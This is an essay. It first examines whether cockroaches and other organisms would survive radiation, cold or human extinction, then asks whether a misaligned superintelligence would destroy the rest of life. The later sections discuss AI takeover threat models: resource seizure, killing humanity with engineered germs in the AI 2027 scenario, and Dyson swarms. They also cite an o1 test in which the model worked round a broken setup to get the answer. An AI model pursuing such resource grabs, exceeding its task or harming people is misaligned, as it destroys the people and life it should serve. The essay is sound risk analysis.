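Insects appear less resistant to radiation the longer researchers track them after exposure. IFLScience reports that only 10 per cent of those flour beetles survived for 30 days. *The lethal and sterile doses of gamma radiation on the museums pest*, a study of carpet beetles, found that no adults given 60,000 rads died in the first week, but 57 per cent were dead after three weeks.

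This helps explain the higher numbers in circulation. Iowa State University Extension's *Cockroaches and "The Bomb"* (1996) gives lethal doses of 67,500 rems for the American cockroach and 90,000 to 105,000 for the German. (For gamma rays, a rem is about the same as a rad.) These are probably doses that kill adults within days. A tenth as much kills most German cockroaches within a month.

Young cockroaches tolerate even less radiation than adults. The Hindu cites a 1963 experiment by Ross and Cochran in which 6,400 rads killed 93 per cent of immature German cockroaches. BBC Science Focus' *Is it true that cockroaches could survive a nuclear holocaust?* says cockroaches can take only six to 15 times the human lethal dose, a claim probably based on that result. San Diego Reader lists 6,400 rads for cockroaches and 400 to 1,000 for humans, a ratio of 6.4 to 16, which nearly matches the BBC's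 range. If so, the popular comparison is between young cockroaches and people in general, and adult cockroaches would do better.

Cockroaches survive radiation better than people largely because of when their cells divide. Radiation does most harm to dividing cells, and in humans the cells that produce blood and immune cells divide all the time. An insect roughly doubles its weight each time it moults, or sheds its hard outer layer, so most of its cells need to divide only once per moult. The biologist Joseph Kunkel, in *The Cockroach FAQ*, estimates that a cockroach moults at most once a week and that its cells divide within a period of about 48 hours. A sudden burst of radiation would therefore hit about three-quarters of cockroaches outside that period, when they are less vulnerable. Kunkel, who has irradiated cockroaches in the laboratory, presents this as an opinion, but it fits the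 fact that adults, which have stopped moulting, are more resistant to radiation.

Fallout, though, would expose cockroaches to radiation for weeks rather than in one burst, so far more of them would be irradiated in the middle of a moult. But the same total dose does less damage when it comes slowly, because cells have time to repair themselves. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

### Survivors that cannot breed

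The cells that produce eggs and sperm keep dividing even in adult insects. Destroying these cells takes far less radiation than killing the insect. Pest controllers use this difference by releasing large numbers of irradiated males, which can still mate but father no young.

Entomologists know a good deal about sterilising doses, partly because of this technique. Bakri, Mehta and Lance (2005), in *Sterilizing insects with ionizing radiation*, report a range from under 500 rads to 30,000 or more. Blaberids, a large family of cockroaches that carry their eggs inside the body, are among the insects sterilised by the lowest doses. So a dose that would kill about half the people exposed to it could sterilise some cockroaches.

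The common household species belong to other families. The Hindu mentions a 1950s finding by Wharton and Wharton that 1,000 rads can interfere with a cockroach's fertility, which may mean much less than complete sterility. The gap between the sterilizing dose and the lethal dose is clearer in fruit flies. In *Effects of Gamma Radiation on the Fertility and Longevity of Drosophila melanogaster*, females exposed to about 8,000 rads as pupae or adults laid few or no eggs. When males received about 16,000 rads, their untreated mates laid the normal number of eggs, but none hatched. *A comparison of the transcriptome of Drosophila melanogaster* gives about 124,000 rads as the dose that kills half of adult males within two days.

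| Organism | Dose in rads | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 450 | About half die | The Hindu |
| Blaberid cockroaches | Under 500 | Sterility | Bakri and colleagues |
| Cockroaches (Wharton and Wharton) | 1,000 | Reduced fertility | The Hindu |
| German cockroaches, young | 6,400 | 93% die | The Hindu |
| Fruit flies, female | About 8,000 | Few or no eggs | *Effects of Gamma Radiation* |
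| German cockroaches | 10,000 | 90% dead after a month | Mental Floss |
| American cockroaches | 67,500 | Death | Iowa State University Extension |
| German cockroaches | 100,000 | All dead by the second day | The Hindu |
| Flour beetles | 100,000 | 90% dead after 30 days | IFLScience |
| Fruit flies, male | About 124,000 | Half die within two days | *A comparison of the transcriptome* |
| A parasitic wasp | 180,000 | Death | San Diego Reader |

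MythBusters counted only the cockroaches that were still alive. Mark Elgar, a biologist at the University of Melbourne, called the results incomplete because a species survives only if its members can produce viable eggs.

In the attack that Schell imagined, the average dose across the United States passed 10,000 rads in the first week. Going by the television test, perhaps one German cockroach in ten would be alive a month after that dose, and the survivors might well be sterile. Many other insects might well be sterile too, because less than 20,000 rads is enough to sterilise most insect families. Schell's republic of insects could therefore die out sooner than lethal doses alone suggest.

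Still, doses would vary around the average, because some places would get little fallout and some insects would be underground. A metre of packed earth cuts gamma radiation from fallout by a factor of about a thousand, which would reduce a dose of 10,000 rads to 10. American cockroaches often live in sewers, and Kunkel notes that a female can store sperm from one mating and use it for three or more batches of eggs. A few sheltered females could be enough to start a new population.

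### The German cockroach without people

Radiation resistance would not help cockroaches survive many of the disasters that could end humanity. A pandemic, for instance, would expose them to no radiation, but it would kill the people who heat the buildings they live in and drop the food they eat.

The German cockroach, the world's most common cockroach pest, lives in buildings on every inhabited continent and in no known natural habitat. *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread* (Tang, Vargo and colleagues, 2024) compared the DNA of 281 German cockroaches from 17 countries and found that the species split from the Asian cockroach only about 2,100 years ago, probably by adapting to human settlements in India or Myanmar. It spread west to the Middle East about 1,200 years ago, perhaps in soldiers' bread baskets, and reached Europe about 270 years ago. It colonised most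 of the rest of the world in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Steamships had shortened voyages that many cockroaches had previously not survived, and indoor heating let the species live in places that had been too cold for it.

Theo Evans, one of the researchers, calls the German cockroach "fully domesticated" in the University of Western Australia's *Scientists solve 250-year-old mystery of German cockroaches* (2024). If he is right, its prospects without us look more like a farm animal's than a wild insect's.

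Cold would be the most immediate problem. Kunkel keeps German cockroaches alive for months at 16°C with water and no food, but finds that a refrigerator at 10°C kills them. Someone who wrote to Kunkel from Edmonton, Canada, had read that half die within an hour at minus 10°C. Kunkel agreed that extreme cold should kill them, but warned that a few might survive in a mouse nest or beside rotting material, which gives off heat.

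Milder cold slows their breeding. At 30°C, a female takes about 24 days to produce a case of eggs and carry it until the eggs hatch. Under Kunkel's rule, this time doubles with each five-degree drop, so it would be 96 days at 20°C. In most places with hard winters, the first winter without heating would probably kill nearly all the cockroaches.

In the tropics cockroaches wouldn't need heating, and abandoned shops and kitchens would feed them for a while. Kunkel says they will also eat the glue in book bindings. But the German cockroach has no known wild populations in warm countries either, so something other than temperature must keep it indoors. Part of the reason may be predators or competition from species better suited to life outside.

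The German cockroach might not remain the dominant cockroach in buildings for long. Tang and colleagues attribute its success against about 40 other pest cockroaches to its insecticide resistance, which would no longer be an advantage once nobody was spraying. It could well last for years in warm towns, but there is no clear reason it would last indefinitely.

If the German cockroach died out, little evolutionary diversity would be lost, because the Asian cockroach is a close relative. The Asian cockroach lives outdoors around the Bay of Bengal and has spread through farmland in the southern United States. The two species differ by only about 0.6 per cent in the gene that Tang and colleagues compared. According to Kunkel they can interbreed, so some German cockroaches might leave descendants that way. Hawks notes in *The evolutionary mystery of the German cockroach* that other household cockroaches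 still have natural habitats in their regions of origin. The American cockroach, which probably comes from Africa despite its name, is therefore more likely than the German cockroach to outlive us.

### Wild cockroaches

Of the more than 4,000 species of cockroach, Kunkel counts only about ten as worldwide pests. Most of the others live in warm forests, many of them under bark or fallen leaves, where they feed on dead plants and animals and are eaten by birds, lizards and small mammals. If a disease killed only humans, these species would lose nothing they depend on, and those in forests that people are now clearing would benefit.

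A nuclear winter would be much harder on cockroaches. Darkness would not starve them straight away, because they can eat dead plants, and a dying forest would supply plenty. Elgar doubts that this would last, since scavengers eventually run out of food if everything else has died. Tropical species have never had to survive a winter, so the cold might kill them before hunger does.

Some northern species are better prepared and could probably get through an unusually long winter. Kunkel has bred two species of wood cockroach from the northern United States that go dormant in late autumn and will not develop further until they have been through a winter. When he kept them warm, they stayed dormant for more than a year. Insects like these would still need some warm months to grow and breed, and after the largest wars the north might not have any for several years.

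The fossil record gives more reason than the experiments to expect cockroaches to survive. Kunkel dates cockroaches to about 250 million years ago, so some of them lived through the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, along with the cold and darkness that followed. This is good evidence about the group, but it gives no assurance about any particular species. The group also includes termites, which Kunkel describes as social cockroaches. Many termites nest underground and eat wood, so they would at least have enough food in a world full of dead trees.

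### Hardier organisms

Cockroaches are among the least radiation-resistant insects. Indiana Public Media reports that some ants can survive up to 225,000 rads, more than twice the dose that killed every cockroach in a televised test. Flour beetles did so well in the same test that the University of Florida suggests they may inherit the world.

But radiation tolerance alone would not keep a species alive. Flour beetles live mostly in stored flour and grain, so they too would lose much of their habitat. The parasitic wasp that tops many popular lists lays its eggs on living caterpillars and would die out if the caterpillars did. Elgar's candidates, ants that dig deep nests, seem more convincing because the soil would protect them from cold as well as fallout.

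Depth may also matter more than toughness for nematodes, the tiny roundworms that live in soil and seabed almost everywhere. In *Attenuation of radiation toxicity by the phosphine resistance factor dihydrolipoamide dehydrogenase (DLD)*, about 40,000 rads killed half the young worms of an ordinary laboratory strain within two days. An adult fruit fly can tolerate about three times that dose. But researchers have found nematodes living more than a kilometre down in South African gold mines, where neither fallout nor a few years of winter would reach them.

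Although the proverb is about cockroaches, bacteria are the most likely survivors. The nematodes in the mines feed on microbes, and microbes also live at greater depths. Some get their energy from chemical reactions in the rock and need no sunlight. Tardigrades tolerate far more radiation than cockroaches, but most live where a disaster at the surface could affect their food supply.

The proverb is true in the weaker sense that some cockroaches would probably outlive us in many disasters. Some would very likely survive a pandemic that wiped us out, and would likely survive a nuclear war that did, because thousands of species live in many different places and the group has survived worse. The survivors would mostly be forest scavengers that few people have ever seen. The kitchen cockroach, which most people have in mind when they repeat the saying, is one of the species most likely to go extinct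 after us.

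## Why a superintelligence might destroy the rest of life too

After a pandemic or nuclear war ends, surviving species can spread into the land that people have left. A misaligned superintelligence that had killed everyone would remain, if it could keep its machines running. It would go on using land, sunlight and raw materials that other species also need.

Forests, fungi and even bacteria would compete with a misaligned AI for sunlight and atoms, and they would lose, according to *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?* (plex, 2024), an article for AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk. The writer, who goes by the name plex, thinks people got used to saying that nature will survive us when thinking about nuclear war or climate change, and now misapply the idea to AI. Another AISafety.info article, *Wouldn’t AI takeover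 leave survivors?*, predicts that a superintelligence with alien goals would make a world "too alien to contain biological life".

In the discussion under the article, plex put the chance that nature would survive a superintelligence that had killed all humans at less than 0.1 per cent. A commenter who found the article overconfident still guessed only about 1 per cent. They thought nature's chances were far better if the AI killed most people but kept a few, though that would not be human extinction.

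Yudkowsky holds the same view, as does Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". Another page, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, includes a parable Soares wrote in 2023, in which a new superintelligence burns every human for fuel, then burns the biosphere, then pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently than the Sun does.

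### From resources to the biosphere

The argument starts from the premise that more resources help with almost any goal. An AI trying to prove theorems can use more computers, and so can one trying to protect itself from rivals. Computers need energy and materials, so an AI could end up taking the planet to supply them, even if it didn't want the planet for its own sake.

The next premise is that living things, or the places where they live, contain something worth taking. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else", and this is equally true of other species. Living matter is also fuel. Soares once estimated from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would yield about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. If so, the land under a forest receives as much energy every ten days as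 burning the forest would yield once. An AI that planned ahead would therefore want the land much more than the wood, but clearing the land would still kill the forest.

The AI must also be able to take what it wants. This is probably the least doubtful step in the argument if it has already killed eight billion people. Other species cannot organise a defence, and humans have wiped out many of them by hunting them or using their land, often without meaning to.

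Finally, the AI must have no reason to stop. Soares compares other species to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Those that remain survive largely because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that cared nothing for living things would have no such reason to keep them. It would not need to be hostile to destroy them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

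Soares's second reason why an AI would kill humans is that we might build another superintelligence to compete with it. This reason does not apply to other species, such as whales. The argument that an AI would also destroy the rest of life therefore rests only on its use of resources, which makes it somewhat weaker than the argument that an AI would kill humans.

Soares argues that an AI could take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, as long as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it used to harvest it. He is answering the common objection that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so an AI could go elsewhere. His argument seems right for an AI that is completely indifferent to living things. It also means that a very slight preference for keeping them around might change the outcome.

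### Land and pollution

Which species died first would depend on where the AI got its energy. If it used 1,000 times as much power as people do now and got it all from solar panels on the ground, the panels would cover about 40 per cent of the world's land, even if they turned all the sunlight that arrives at the top of the atmosphere above them into electricity. Today's panels, which waste most of the light, would need more land than there is.

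Large animals would probably die out first, since a population of elephants or wolves needs a lot of room. Plants and insects that live only in one region would disappear when the panels reached it. Smaller and more adaptable species could survive for a time in the gaps, as many do in cities now. The German cockroach would have heated buildings again, but not the food scraps that people leave.

Life in the sea would last longer, but not necessarily much longer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario about the near future, suggests that an advanced robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of alga that nothing can digest. If it doubled twice a day, it could cover the oceans in two months. The scenario gives this as a speculative upper range for how fast such an economy might grow. Floating machinery on that scale would shade out the plankton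 that nearly all marine animals ultimately feed on.

The factories would pollute, and mining would leave more waste as the AI used up the richest ores and had to dig and process more rock for each tonne of metal. Governments limit pollution mainly because it harms people, but an AI would have reason to limit only the kinds that damaged its machines. It might control acid and dust, but it would have no similar reason to control a chemical that stops frogs from breeding.

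### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. This heat has little effect on the global climate today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But waste heat grows with energy use, and unlike greenhouse warming, it would continue even if nobody emitted any carbon dioxide. In the 1960s, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko pointed out that heat from human energy use would rival the Sun's heat in less than two hundred years at the rate energy use was then growing.

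Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power on average, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Power use would have to grow 6,000-fold, or double about 12.6 times, to match that. At an annual growth rate of *g*, this would take ln(6,000) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the fact that a planet heats up until it radiates as much energy as it takes in. The energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If machines release heat equal to a fraction *r* of the absorbed sunlight, the average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin or 15°C, is multiplied by (1 + *r*)^¼. If they release as much heat as the planet absorbs from the sun, *r* is 1 and the temperature rises by 19 per cent, or about 54°C.

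| Power used on Earth, in terawatts | Warming from waste heat | Doublings from today | Years at 1% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 1°C | 6.4 | 445 | 46 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 6°C | 9.0 | 628 | 66 | 9.0 |
| 87,000 | 42°C | 12.1 | 842 | 88 | 12.1 |
| 120,000 | 54°C | 12.6 | 874 | 91 | 12.6 |

Most of the warming comes at the end. When power use is still five doublings short of matching the sunlight, the planet is only about 2°C warmer. If power use grows by 100 per cent a year, the remaining 52°C arrives in the next five years.

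Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C and 42°C as thresholds. They took the lower one from modelling by Strona and Bradshaw, who found that rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, because species that could stand the heat would lose others they depend on. This is disputable, since similar but much slower warming 56 million years ago caused no mass extinction. Balbi and Lingam also cite an estimate that warming of 12°C would make large parts of the Earth too hot for placental mammals, the group that includes most mammal species.

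At 42°C of warming, Earth's average temperature would be about 57°C. Hardly any animals or plants could live permanently at that temperature, though many microbes grow in hotter springs. Large amounts of water vapour would also start to reach the upper atmosphere, and from there the planet would slowly lose its water to space.

Balbi and Lingam studied technological civilisations in general, including alien ones. They find that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year can make its planet dangerously hot within about 1,000 years, starting from about 0.7 terawatts, which is what people used around 1800. The table starts from today's higher power use, so its times are shorter. Their formula is very simple and leaves out changes in clouds and water vapour. For a case that climate modellers had simulated in detail, it gave 0.36°C of warming where the simulations gave 0.44 to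 0.54°C, so it may underestimate warming somewhat.

An error of that size would make little difference to the timing. If the machines somehow gave off only a tenth as much heat, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or about 24 years at 10 per cent annual growth and just over three years at 100 per cent.

An industry could also eventually release 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, the energy that Sloan and colleagues calculated would bring the oceans to a boil. Machines running at 120,000 terawatts would release that much in about 150 years, but the oceans would not boil in that time because most of the heat would escape to space.

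### Fusion and solar power

The table's figures apply to energy sources such as nuclear fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in atoms. Solar panels on the ground, by contrast, add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the surface beneath them would have reflected. Most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway.

Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat from solar panels as (*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ) times the power collected, where *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and *A*ₛ is the share that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would add heat equal to 30 per cent of the power they collect, while panels over a surface as dark as themselves would add none. At 1,000 times today's power use, fusion would warm the planet by about 11°C, and black panels by about 3.5°C. The formula counts all the absorbed light as useful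 power, so real panels would add more heat per watt of electricity, but fusion plants waste energy too.

Solar power on the ground also has a limit. If black panels covered the entire planet, the Earth would absorb all the sunlight that reaches it and warm by about 27°C, but no further. Fusion has no such limit within any relevant period, because the planet would overheat long before the fuel ran out. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) estimates that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to run machines at 120,000 terawatts for some four million years.

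Solar power would heat the planet less than fusion because it uses light that was already arriving, but that doesn't make it better for wildlife, since plants were using some of that light. Fusion would leave more land free at first, but then make it too hot. An AI could cool the planet with sunshades in space, but these would also leave plants with less light.

A hotter planet would make computers harder to cool, so the AI might limit its power use on Earth. That might not protect other species, because machines can run in temperatures that would kill a deer. To protect them, the limit would have to keep warming below 12°C, and there is no particular reason why the AI's cooling needs would set it there.

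### Darkness, and the end of the deep microbes

An AI that wanted much more power than the Earth could shed as heat would have to collect it in space. The usual proposal is a *Dyson swarm*, a vast set of satellites around the Sun that captures most of its light. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out in 2013 how one might be built from Mercury. As Drescher recounts, each batch of satellites would power the mining for the next, and the job would take 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four.

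A full swarm at Mercury's distance would sit between the Earth and the Sun. Sunlight on Earth would hardly change until about year 27 of construction. It would then fall by a few per cent in the following year and almost entirely disappear over the next two or three. Drescher expects the Earth's surface to freeze within months and the oceans to take centuries. That may overstate the cold, since the satellites would have to give off waste heat as infrared radiation and some of it would reach the Earth. But plants cannot live on infrared, and even seeds and buried roots that might outlast a nuclear winter would eventually die because the sunlight would not return.

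*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) similarly concludes that life on Earth could persist only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit. A sphere that large would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would send heat back inwards, so the danger would be warming.

Darkness would kill nearly all plants and algae, then the animals that eat them. Communities around volcanic vents on the sea floor would last longer, but the animals there breathe oxygen that plants and algae made, and that oxygen would eventually run low. The deep microbes that need no sunlight would be almost unaffected, because the Earth's own heat would keep them warm. If the planet overheated instead, they would still do better than most life, although the layer of rock cool enough for them would become thinner.

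Only destroying the rock would kill them all. plex expects this too, arguing that a planet uses its atoms poorly because almost all of its matter is buried out of reach, with millions of tonnes under every square metre of surface. Self-copying factories might strip-mine the entire Earth and fire the material into space.

Pulling the whole Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, far more energy than the other stages. An industry using 120,000 terawatts would need about 66 million years to supply that. A finished Dyson swarm, which Drescher estimates would provide about 10²⁶ watts of useful power, could do it in a month. The swarm would therefore darken the Earth well before the planet was pulled apart, and the deep microbes would outlive everything else by years at least. If the AI had no use for the planet's bulk, these microbes might survive as long as they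 would have without the AI.

### The version in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to put dates on a story like this. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published it in April 2025 as a fictional scenario with two endings, one of which they call the race ending. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

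In the race ending of AI 2027, two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, merge into one. By late 2028 its factories are making a million robots a month, and by early 2030 the factories and robots have filled their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months the AI builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, so wild animals start losing their land before the people die. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered germs triggered by a chemical spray, and drones hunt down the rest.

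In a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, the AI has launched trillions of tonnes of material into orbit around the Sun by 2035, and laboratories, data centres and particle colliders have taken over the surface of the Earth. A memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, with brain scans where appropriate. These records are the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era".

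The story never describes how the other species die, and its own figures do not quite support all of them dying. A few trillion tonnes is less than a billionth of the Earth's mass, so the deep rock and its microbes would be almost untouched. If power use doubled every year from 2028 to 2035, starting at today's level, it would reach about 2,600 terawatts and warm the Earth by about 1.5°C. Construction would therefore have to cause most of the deaths, unless growth was much faster. The authors think it could be, noting that a car factory can make its own weight in cars in less than a year and that some plants and insects reproduce in weeks.

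The stored genomes imply that the AI considers other species worth recording but not worth leaving alive. This fits its goals in the scenario, which are to do research and gain knowledge, because a file is enough for those purposes.

### Where the argument could fail

All the dates depend on growth continuing, and it may not. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a civilisation might level off instead of overheating its planet. They mention a study of ten possible futures for the Earth's technology 1,000 years from now, five of which involve no growth. An AI economy could run short of some material or reach the size it needed. If it stopped at 100 times today's power use, its waste heat would warm the planet by little more than 1°C. Many species would still lose their habitat, but the result would be closer to a severe version of what humans are doing now than to the end of complex life.

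Expanding into space might also become easier than expanding on Earth before the Earth was ruined. Internet Policy Review's *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* (2026) describes plans by SpaceX, Blue Origin and Google for data centres in orbit. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, the main attraction is energy, because solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. Mercury is also a better source of material for a Dyson swarm than the Earth, because launching a kilogram from the Earth takes about seven times as much energy.

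An AI could collect an enormous amount of energy without killing the forests. One of Peters's designs, a partial sphere of solar panels a little over twice as far from the Sun as we are, could turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity, nearly 800 billion times the power that people use now, while warming the Earth by less than 3°C. Universe Today reported his work under the headline *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, but that isn't true of this design.

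A superintelligence would have to build its first factories, mines and rockets on Earth, and at 100 per cent growth its waste heat would reach the 6°C threshold in only nine years. Once it had moved into space, it could get resources more easily there, so the Earth would matter less to it. But an AI that wanted as much as possible would still come back for the Earth's remaining resources.

Much depends on whether a superintelligence would want as much as possible. An AI with a limited task might finish and stop. One objection to plex's article is that many goals concern how things happen as well as what results, and an AI might care about staying within certain bounds while it worked. Defenders of the argument reply that even a limited task can call for more resources, because the AI could always use them to check its work or guard against interference. This seems plausible for a system that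 cares only about certainty, but it is less convincing for AI systems in general, since most people who finish a job do not use everything around them to check it.

In another exchange in Soares's parable, an engineer says that the AI's values will surely be too complex for it to pursue one thing forever. A colleague replies that humans have complex values too, but would never set aside a spare galaxy for making titanium cubes. Similarly, an AI with many goals might have none that involves preserving other species.

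There may also be more than one AI. If several were competing and most had modest aims, one that kept expanding could end up with most of the land and energy. The others would have to stop it, which would also take resources.

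## Why an AI might spare other species

A misaligned AI with uses for the whole planet would destroy the rest of life unless it had a reason not to. People who think nature might survive have suggested several reasons. Animals are no threat to an AI, and the Earth is a trivial share of what it could own. An AI that learned from human writing might be fond of living things or curious about them, or somebody might pay it to leave them alone.

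### Animals are no threat

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) points out that people might build a rival superintelligence. An AI could therefore wipe out humanity for its own security, perhaps with a germ that infects only people, but this motive would give it no reason to kill other species.

This motive probably matters most for a fairly weak AI. In a comment under Soares's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that strong would have little need to kill us for security. A weaker one might be able to kill everyone but unable to control anyone it left alive, so killing everyone would be the safer choice. This is probably the most likely way for an AI to cause human-only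 extinction, at least at first.

But the AI would not stay weak. With humans gone, it could build as much as it liked, and it could cover the deer's range with solar panels even though deer pose no threat. Christiano also thinks that several AIs might fight each other. In a close war, a lead of a few days could decide the winner, so each side might grab the nearest land and fuel, which would leave animals no safer than people.

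### A little sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answers them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

He grants that the Earth is a tiny part of what an AI could have. A planet of radius *R* at a distance *d* from the Sun receives *R*²/(4*d*²) of the Sun's light. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million kilometres, so it receives roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI with a Dyson swarm could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the Sun's light.

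Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for money. The same share of his $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you that, but he won't do it just because he can. Similarly, an AI with no interest in forests would gain very slightly by closing the gap, and would have no reason not to. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. Arnault could give away $77 only about 2.2 billion times before running out of money, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

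Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the Arnault example. One pointed out under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is about 1.3 million times the $77, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader thought it mattered that we would be asking to keep sunlight we already receive, which seems a more modest request than asking for a gift.

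These replies show that Arnault is a poor example, but the argument from size still fails. Arnault gives to causes he cares about. Yudkowsky says Arnault could just as easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that what he does with the money depends almost entirely on what he wants. Yudkowsky is right on this narrow point. If sparing other species took few resources, a weak motive would be enough, but the AI would still need one.

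The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect this is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems teaches it to be tenacious. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a way to start the program and make it output the answer. This is decent evidence that companies will build AIs that don't give up easily, but we can infer little from it about whether such an AI would care about anything besides its task.

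Letting sunlight reach Earth may not be the largest sacrifice an AI would make to spare nature. The gap in the swarm would matter only once the swarm was nearly finished, and by then factories on Earth might already have overheated the planet. An AI that wanted to keep the forests would have to limit its industry much earlier, while that industry was still small and any delay would slow all later growth.

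### Caring a little

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable for people would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Since the AI could go on to use the resources of many galaxies, he estimated the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of everything it would ever have.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He adds that preserving the Earth's environment would take a larger share of resources than just keeping people alive, but probably still less than a billionth.

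Sparing other species would take so little of an AI's resources that almost any liking for living things could be enough. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, with a good chance that some small part of them favours the creatures it has dealt with. Companies also train AI systems to imitate human writing, much of which expresses affection for animals and landscapes.

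Greenblatt thinks an AI that had taken over would be about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He sees around a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss, or it might be racing other AIs. It might also never get round to acting on the motive, just as people and organisations rarely do much about their smallest priorities. After adding the other ways people could die, he estimates about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over.

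A reader who found his reasoning sensible put the chance that the AI would care even a little at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Most of that came from the possibility of trade with aliens, and only about 1 per cent from preferences the AI picked up in training. So two people using the same argument differ more than fivefold on its main input.

Soares believes that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that would last as it became far more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness depends on many accidents of our evolution that AI training would not repeat. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents all made humans kinder, kindness can't be so rare among minds. He also notes that the only species known to be capable of building AI cares slightly about weaker creatures. One example is limited evidence, but it makes it hard to defend a near-zero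 chance that an AI would care too.

All these estimates are about concern for humans, though. Greenblatt warns that an AI with only a very slight motive to spare people might keep them in a shelter, or as computer copies of their brains, while it boiled the oceans. It would have to care about the oceans themselves to save them, or care about people enough to give them what they asked for. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay calls this the difference between "caring a little" and "caring enough". An AI willing to use a few resources to keep you alive might let you die if providing air and food came to require many more, and keeping a whole planet habitable would take more than keeping one person alive.

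### What human conservation suggests

People often hope that an AI would protect us, or nature as a whole, the way humans protect some of the animals that are much less powerful than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares are skeptical in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main reason is that they expect an AI to have strange desires of its own, which would make a wish to preserve nature an unlikely coincidence. They also doubt that a humanlike wish to preserve nature would work out well.

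Their evidence is that humans are very selective about which species they care about. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with hardly anyone noticing. Many people would happily get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

People might also change the species they kept. Jewel wasps and screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with advanced enough technology would really leave this alone when they could alter the insects to numb their victims or lay eggs in plants. An AI might similarly preserve humanity but remove loneliness or music. Soares also replied to Christiano that humans who decided to preserve the environment might still make deep changes to it.

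Yudkowsky and Soares mostly warn about what would happen to people, but applied to other species, their argument implies that an AI might keep a version of nature that suited its own tastes. If it liked the colours of coral reefs, it might preserve the colours without caring about the fish. Such changes could be good or bad for the animals. Someone who hopes that something will be left alive could still accept many of them, since a world with pandas and without screwworms would have far more life than bare rock.

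The human record supports both sides. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a LessWrong post, says that nature reserves now cover 18.43 per cent of the world and that governments are struggling to reach their goal of 30 per cent by 2030. Some of these areas are only lightly managed, and some may contain industry. Even allowing for that, humans have set aside far more than a billionth of their territory.

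On the other hand, Kaiho's estimates suggest that 15 to 21 per cent of land vertebrate species could die out even without a nuclear war. Unlike an AI, people depend on nature for food and clean water, yet they have done this kind of damage, mostly because they wanted the land or the timber.

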